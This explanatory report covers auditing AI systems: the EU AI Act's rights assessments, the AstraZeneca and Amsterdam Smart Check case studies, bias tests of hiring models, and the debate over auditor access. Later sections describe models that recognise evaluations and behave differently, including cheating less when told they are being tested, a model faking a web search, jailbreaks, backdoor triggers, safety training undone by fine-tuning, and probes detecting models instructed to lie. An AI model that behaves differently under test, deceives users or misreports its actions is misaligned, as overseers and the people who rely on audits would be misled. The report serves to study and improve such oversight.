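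Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how staff will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A public employment agency would have to carry out the assessment for a high-risk hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer would not.

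The duty starts on the same day as the requirements for hiring tools, according to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026). The official form is still a draft questionnaire, on which the European Commission invites comments in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Organisations that want to start earlier can find unofficial models, such as DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form that combines the rights assessment with the one required by data protection law.

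For researchers with EU funding, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note without official force, covers how to combine a rights assessment with an ethics assessment. The method Rijo describes for these researchers uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right. It rules out numerical scores and averages across rights, so good data protection cannot cancel out serious discrimination. Somebody still has to decide whether the discrimination is serious, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which a deployer must give up its plan.

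### The audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi followed AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and went through an audit against the principles it had published in November 2020. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, they joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. An outside firm carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021, reviewing the company's overall arrangements and then a few projects in depth.

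The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Around four full-time staff had also been introducing the principles across the company during 2020 and 2021. The auditors ran no technical tests on any AI system, which puzzled at least one employee, who said in an interview that they could not see what the audit had to do with AI.

Most of the difficulties were organisational. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that their team did only large-scale statistics. AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a standard statistical test in a data analysis. The company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to help choose the projects they examined, which is a weakness.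 Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the training data for systems bought from other companies. When the audit began, some parts of the company had still not heard of the document that explained the principles.

The approaching audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show. Open-ended questions worked better than a yes-or-no checklist because staff had to explain why they had built a system as they did. But the study did not measure whether any AI system became fairer or safer, and Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that an audit of this kind cannot establish what effects a system has. They also disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, though the findings are not especially flattering to the company, which gives some reassurance about bias.

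### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further and tested its system, Smart Check, on real people. The city began designing it in 2019 to pick out the welfare applications that needed investigation. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud after using an algorithm to look for it. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

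Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a detailed account of the city's attempt to build a fair AI system for welfare. An investigation can involve bank records or an unannounced home visit, and more than half of the investigations into welfare applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems more often. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

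The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to those facts. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's official register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city carried out data protection and human rights assessments and planned training to stop staff trusting the score too much. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

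The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. The city continued the experiment, though Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input".

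Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on the previous year's applications before using it on live ones, and investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
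| Flagged, as a share of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure, on the grounds that it spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality also fared almost twice as badly under the model as those with a Western one. Caseworkers' mistakes, by contrast, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

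The data scientists then adjusted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to the rest, and they did the reverse among sound applications. This almost closed the gap between the two groups. It did not help men, whom the model still wrongly flagged more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. An imperfect model cannot equalise every measure when groups differ in the share of their applications that deserve investigation, but even a crude model can improve on several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports' claim that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed is therefore too broad.

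The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications over a few months in 2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

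More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off score was too low. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found no equally clear reason for the reversed bias, and the 22% figure comes without a margin of error. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 72 men and 88 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large almost one time in five. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, chance would do so about one time in twenty. The pilot clearly showed that the model did not work as intended, but the evidence of a new bias against women may be weaker than it looks.

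Outsiders know this much because the city cooperated. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, explains that data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The pilot's manager had wanted about twelve more months to improve the model. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing staff did most of the work. Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had shown that they were biased. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on that bias several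 times.

### Whether ethics reviews change decisions

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, told the journalists that Amsterdam had used every tool that specialists in responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". On this view, an ethics review makes a decision look respectable after officials have made it.

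The order of events gives him a good deal of support. The only formal body representing welfare applicants asked for the project to end, but had no power to stop it. Elected councillors learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all.

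Smart Check was more open than most such projects. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that private-sector ethics audits tend to lack strong stakeholder involvement, measures of success and external reporting. AstraZeneca's audit fits that description fairly well, since it was meant for the company's own decision-makers.

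Some reviews have influenced the systems they examined. When Z-Inspection examined a tool to help dermatologists recognise malignant skin lesions, a disagreement between experts led the developers to rethink the tool's main goal. The tool was still at the design stage, when changes are easy to make. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council got variables removed, and the team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the first model's bias.

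The pilot did end Smart Check, but it had three features that the earlier impact assessments and expert consultations lacked. The city had said in advance that it would look for bias and compare the model with caseworkers, the data came from real applications, and a politician who would have to defend the results could stop the project. The earlier reviews did not stop it. De Zwart's charge therefore seems largely right about whether to build a system, and much weaker about how to build it or whether to keep it. Article 27 would probably not have changed this in Amsterdam. The city would have had to notify a regulator of its assessment, but the Participation Council would still have had no veto.

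## Testing behaviour from the outside

Amsterdam's officials counted the people Smart Check flagged and learned that it had failed, without examining the model's internals. An auditor with black-box access works in much the same way. She can compare outcomes between groups, submit pairs of inputs that differ in one trait, run a benchmark, or ask experts to try to make the system misbehave. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of the most capable models rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

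### Outcome statistics and the four-fifths rule

The simplest check needs only a record of who applied and who got through. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who got through, and its impact ratio is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{the group's selection rate}}{\text{the highest selection rate of any group}}$$

The 0.80 threshold from the Barcelona audit is known as the four-fifths rule, and its legal source is the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The rule is part of guidelines that several agencies adopted in August 1978, according to *Questions & Answers* from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how that law may apply to AI selection tools. New York City's bias-audit law also relies on ratios like the one in the four-fifths rule.

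Suppose the ranking tool puts 40% of men and 32% of women on the shortlist. The ratio is 0.32/0.40, or exactly 0.80, so the tool just passes. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two groups that the tool treats alike. With $n$ people in each group and an overall selection rate of 36%, the result is

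$$\frac{0.40-0.32}{\sqrt{0.36\times 0.64\times \frac{2}{n}}}$$

With 100 people per group, the gap is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With 1,000 per group, it is about 3.7 standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in 5,000. The ratio is 0.80 in both cases. In the smaller sample, shortlisting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.775, and the tool would fail.

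A significance test can also mislead if the auditor ignores the size of the gap. With 100,000 people per group, rates of 40% and 39% differ by more than four standard errors, yet their ratio is 0.975. The auditor should report the rates, the ratio and the number of people in each group.

The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or rejections. The tool in the example rejects 60% of men and 68% of women, so the ratio of men's rejection rate to women's is 0.88. That sounds much milder than the 0.80 for acceptances, although the decisions are the same. No version of the ratio shows why the gap exists. The women may have applied for more competitive jobs, or the tool may have marked them down for being women.

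### Matched pairs

To separate those explanations, an auditor can submit two versions of one application that differ only in the name. If the tool consistently prefers one version, the name must be the reason. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls such tests the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination. It also describes them as expensive, because each kind of job needs dozens of matched résumés and the auditor has to repeat the tests whenever the developer retrains the model. The paper proposes having language models write the résumés. That should save a lot of work, though someone still has to check that the versions are equally strong.

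In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 language models from eight providers using matched pairs of job applicants. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They gave each model the advertisement and one applicant's profile, and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview.

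| Model | Release | "Yes" rate for White names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 percentage points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 510. It gave both applicants the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs, which don't affect the gap. If names had no effect, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided about evenly, with a typical gap of about 37 between the two counts ($\sqrt{1396}\approx 37$).

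None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points.

The averages understate how often models gave different answers to otherwise identical applicants. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of those differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of three points. Even the most consistent of the newer models did so in 547 pairs. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name isn't helped when another applicant benefits from his, so the report should give the number of these pairs alongside the gap.

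The design gives good evidence that names affected these models' answers to this prompt. It gives weaker evidence about change over time, because the panel includes only one model from 2023, and Gao and colleagues did not test their suggestion that changes in training explain the reversal. They also tested the models themselves rather than finished hiring products, and switched off the reasoning feature where a model had one.

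An audit's result can also depend on which output it measures. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each and asked five models to estimate a suitable salary. Each model played both a regular recruiter and a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The two studies used mostly different models, so they do not contradict each other. But an auditor who looked only at interview decisions might well have concluded that current models favour women, while one who looked only at pay would have concluded that they favour men.

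The salary study also shows how hard it is to change just one trait. Its male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller experiment on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the descriptive words separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Male names, titles and pronouns raised the salary estimate in four of eight combinations of model and role, while male-coded wording raised it in all eight. Much of the original gap therefore came from words the researchers had added. If people describe men and women differently, the effect will also occur in practice, but an employer would need to address the wording as well as hide the names.

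Tools that write summaries for recruiters need another measure. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) produced nearly a million summaries from 1,073 synthetic résumés and found that names mainly affected the evaluative language, rather than the facts the models reported.

### Benchmarks and attacks by experts

Benchmark scores are useful only if the benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures what the assessor wants to know. COMPL-AI's general fairness tests had weak validity for assessing a hiring tool.

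Validity can also decline over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that once most systems answer most questions correctly, comparisons depend on the few hard questions that remain. If every good system answers the same 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, only the other 50 can be used to compare them. If a system gets half of those 50 right, its score on them has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a modest lead over a rival may be luck.

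Expert attackers try an input, study the reply and adapt the next attempt, rather than working from a fixed list. With the ranking tool, they might hide instructions in a CV, then rephrase them each time they have no effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, draws on its research on more than 30 advanced systems in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

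A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but ordinary users may rarely encounter it. An unsuccessful attack shows only that the testers found no way through in the time they had. A report that experts found no jailbreak therefore means very little unless it states how many hours they spent. Developers combine attacks with other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

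### What a clean result shows

Suppose an auditor runs 300 tests and the tool passes them all. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the auditor cannot reasonably rule out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So if $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The sample of 59 software releases needed to catch a 5% rate of skipped tests comes from the same formula. The last column of the table below assumes the tool handles 100,000 applications a year.

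| Clean tests | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

To support a claim that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 tests, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If the system fails one test, the auditor needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim. If whoever marks the tests notices only half of the failures, the auditor needs about 60,000 tests with no failures noticed.

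The tests must also be independent. An auditor could make 30,000 applications by putting 1,000 names on each of 30 CVs. That might test the effect of names thoroughly, but it would be closer to 30 tests than 30,000 for a fault that depends on the CV's layout.

### Inputs that differ from real use

The $3/n$ limit applies only to the kind of input the auditor tested. Test writers tend to choose short, tidy or deliberately difficult cases, but real users send long, messy ones. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working in hiring tests once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

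Evaluators can build tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed such use of their data, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer, unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast how the model would behave after release, then compared the forecast with its actual behaviour. In 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 12 times, and OpenAI's usual set of deliberately challenging prompts did so seven times.

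The forecasts were sometimes poor. The researchers expected that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues work at OpenAI, so they deserve credit for reporting both results.

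Outside auditors do not have access to these conversations. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts from public chats were still right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. An auditor of a hiring tool could make better forecasts if the employer gave her last year's applications, because those are the kind of input the tool has to handle.

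Tests with realistic inputs can still miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it, and by the $3/n$ rule an auditor would need 30 million conversations without a failure to rule out a higher rate. Expert attackers are more likely to find such a failure, but they cannot estimate how often it will happen.

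### Leaked benchmarks

A model's training data may have included the test questions, in which case its score partly measures memory. Researchers call this contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check for it on four base models, which are released before being trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with the correct answers, none of which were in the input.

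Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake in one of them. When its scores were recalculated with no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models compared. Two of the others lost less than two points.

Giving no credit for memorised answers is harsh, since a model might also have been able to work them out. But the researchers counted only exact matches, so they would have missed questions that a model had learned in other words. ERNIE's original score is clearly poor evidence of its real ability, which is hard to estimate from these figures.

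*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that difficult questions are less likely to leak, because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer websites copy them. That is probably true on average but not a safe assumption, since ERNIE also reproduced 35% of the main set of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions.

Assessors can write new questions and keep them private, or alter familiar ones. In a test of 89 coding tasks, small changes to the requirements or starting code reduced the success rate of the agent Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, so the drop may not all be due to overfitting. Overfitting is less of a problem in a matched-pair audit, because there is no correct answer to memorise and the auditor can write new pairs each time.

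### Silent model changes

Many companies use a language model by sending requests to a provider's servers and receiving text back. The provider can change what is on the servers without telling them. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing one model with another from drift, in which a service keeps its name but behaves differently because its configuration has changed.

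Auditors can detect some model replacements from the text of the replies alone. One method distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy by sending eight specially written questions. Partial replacement is harder to detect because most replies still come from the right model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested a method for this on real services. When a provider sent 10% of requests to a different model, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services in no more than 6.9% of checks. A positive result is therefore enough to justify questioning the provider, but not to accuse it of cheating.

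Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They say it should state the conditions under which it is valid and expire when those conditions are no longer met. For the ranking tool, the auditor could give the employer a fixed set of a few hundred applications to run through it every week, with an agreed limit on how much the scores may change.

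### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use, but language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

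Many tests are easy for AI models to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned obvious clues such as exam-style questions. These experiments asked the models directly, so the results may overstate what models recognise without prompting. Auditors also cannot rely on a model to disclose that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

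It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises studies in which altering a model's awareness of a test shifted its safety-related behaviour, though the direction varied by model, and another study in which the effects were small at most. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, had a large effect.

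A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, so it needs repeating. If it holds more widely, passing a safety test would be little evidence of how such a model behaves elsewhere.

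Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of transcripts as tests, almost the same share as for transcripts of real use. To test a hiring tool this way, an auditor would submit realistic applications through the normal website, without placeholder employers or identical formatting. This will not always be enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguish test prompts from real ones in their internal activations, which an auditor with black-box access cannot see.

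## How far inside the model an auditor must see

An auditor who suspects that a model recognises her tests could look for signs of this in its activations, but few developers let auditors see them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that companies often restrict outside evaluators of the most capable models to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added. How much this limits an auditor seems to depend on what she wants to find out.

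### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss important faults. A system has far too many possible inputs to try, so she has to guess which ones matter. Suppose a dishonest engineer has trained the CV-ranking tool to give top marks to any CV containing a secret three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, and a 500-word CV contains about 500 of them, so trying them all would take about two billion CVs. Unless she guessed the phrase, her tests would not reveal the fault.

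White-box access gives the auditor a better way to search for inputs that make the model fail. She can guide the search with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if she slightly changed any number in the input or the network. This works very well on images, where a program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it is harder with text because words can't be changed in such small steps. Casper and colleagues also note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had developed them on an open model, to which they had full access, and then tried them on the closed one. This shows the value of white-box methods, but also that an auditor without white-box access to the target can sometimes use attacks developed on another model.

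An auditor could also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on new examples. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and from outside, a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model has the dangerous knowledge. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who does the same learns what the model could do if somebody stole it, or if the developer sold customers the ability to fine-tune it.

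A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to match. The same reasoning applies to whether the ranking tool uses an applicant's sex. But an auditor can report only that her own classifier failed, and a better one might have succeeded.

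Some faults are easier to find in the training data than in the model. Researchers who examined widely used image and text collections found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Outside auditors also benefit from seeing the developer's own test results, because they can then spend their time on different tests.

### The case against

Companies mainly object that access could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data and copy its abilities into another model.

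Deeper access adds to these risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who sees output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and one who sees activations and gradients might recover some of its parameters. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Company staff also have to supervise the evaluators.

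While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google went further and claimed that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google is at least partly right about source code, which reveals little about what a neural network has learned, but that is not a reason to deny auditors access to the weights or the data.

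Casper and colleagues also doubt that auditors are the main danger. AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, so employees may carry more know-how to competitors than auditors do. This seems fair about know-how, but it is less reassuring about theft of the weights, because every extra person with access adds some risk.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more moderate case for black-box access, which they consider the minimum needed for an informative audit. It gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than stronger access. They also consider its results guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which now looks too strong a claim because some models can recognise a test and a dishonest developer could tamper with the answers. They also ask when an auditor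 needs more than black-box access, a question Cen later took up with Goyal and Ho.

### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho treat access, data and compute as three resources. A company that refuses to show its model's hidden layers (the layers between input and output) might still allow more queries, and an auditor can buy compute. Their study measures, in five steps, how far one resource can replace another.

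1. Choose something to measure, such as a fairness gap, and a score for how accurately the auditor measures it.
2. Design a probe that turns what the auditor sees into an answer.
3. Define the resources. Access runs from the output through the logits or word probabilities to the hidden layers. Data means the number of queries or transcripts, and compute means the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.
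4. Train and test the probe at every combination of the three.
5. Draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height.

If an auditor can get equally good results with a lot of access and little data or with little access and a lot of data, she can trade one for the other. If more access never improves her results, she has little reason to fight for it. She could not make this comparison during a real audit, because it requires every level of access and the right answers in advance. It is meant to give researchers general patterns that she can use when negotiating.

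#### Fairness gaps

The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average answers for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, deliberately giving some wide gaps and others narrow ones. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries to each classifier.

Data and compute mattered most. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, at least for medium and large probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the main problem is sampling error, as it was with the shortlisting rates of men and women. If about half of each group gets a "yes", an auditor who counts the answers has a standard error of 50 percentage points with 4 queries, split evenly between the groups, and 10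 points with 100. A trained probe can do better, but it is also subject to sampling error. An auditor who wants to know whether the ranking tool favours men should therefore probably ask for more applications before asking for access to the hidden layers.

#### Manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by secretly returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. With the ranking tool, the auditor might submit a woman's CV and receive the score for a similar man's CV. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing the closest input that received the opposite answer with similar confidence.

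The probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. *EvalDetectBench* used the same measure for models that had to tell tests from real use. A perfect probe scores 1.00. When the probe saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or compute it had. A "yes" is a plausible answer and doesn't reveal which input produced it.

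Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the logit added 0.08 and access to the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.7, a real improvement but still far from reliable detection. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but a bigger probe rarely did.

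The simulated developer also cheated in a simple way, by handing over the true activations for the wrong input. A more determined developer might invent activations to match the right input. Goyal and colleagues expect activations from many layers to be harder to fake than a single answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

#### Lies by language models

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true or false, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions.

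| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

These are AUROC figures, averaged over the four models. At 0.90, the probe ranks a random honest reply as more suspicious than a random lie one time in ten, and at 0.98, one time in fifty. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. Almost all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give auditors most of what they need for this task by releasing activations from one layer.

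The averages hide large differences between models. Using the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, access to deeper layers kept improving the score, though extra data could replace that access. A rule that suits one model may therefore give auditors more access than they need to another model, or too little.

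A probe that scores 0.98 might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a hundred were a lie, the probe would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies out of every 10,000, and an auditor would still have to tell them apart.

The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested them, without retraining, on models that denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose, changed their answer under similar pressure, or claimed the opposite of their usual self-description. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. For changed answers, it was close to guessing, at 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

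Extra resources sometimes made this worse. Scores on new lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined slightly for probes that saw hidden layers, while scores on familiar lies kept rising. This is probably because the probes partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason. An auditor rarely knows what kind of lie she is looking for, so the 0.67 on new lies is probably a better guide to a real audit than the 0.98 on familiar ones.

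#### How far the results reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features and three small hidden layers, and Goyal and colleagues used artificial data for them. The probes were also small, with at most 200,000 parameters for fairness gaps and 30,000 for lies. A better method might extract more from the same access. The contour lines show whichever of 64 runs did best on the test data, but in practice an auditor would not know which of her runs was best. Only the third task involved large language models, and its transcripts came from a benchmark.

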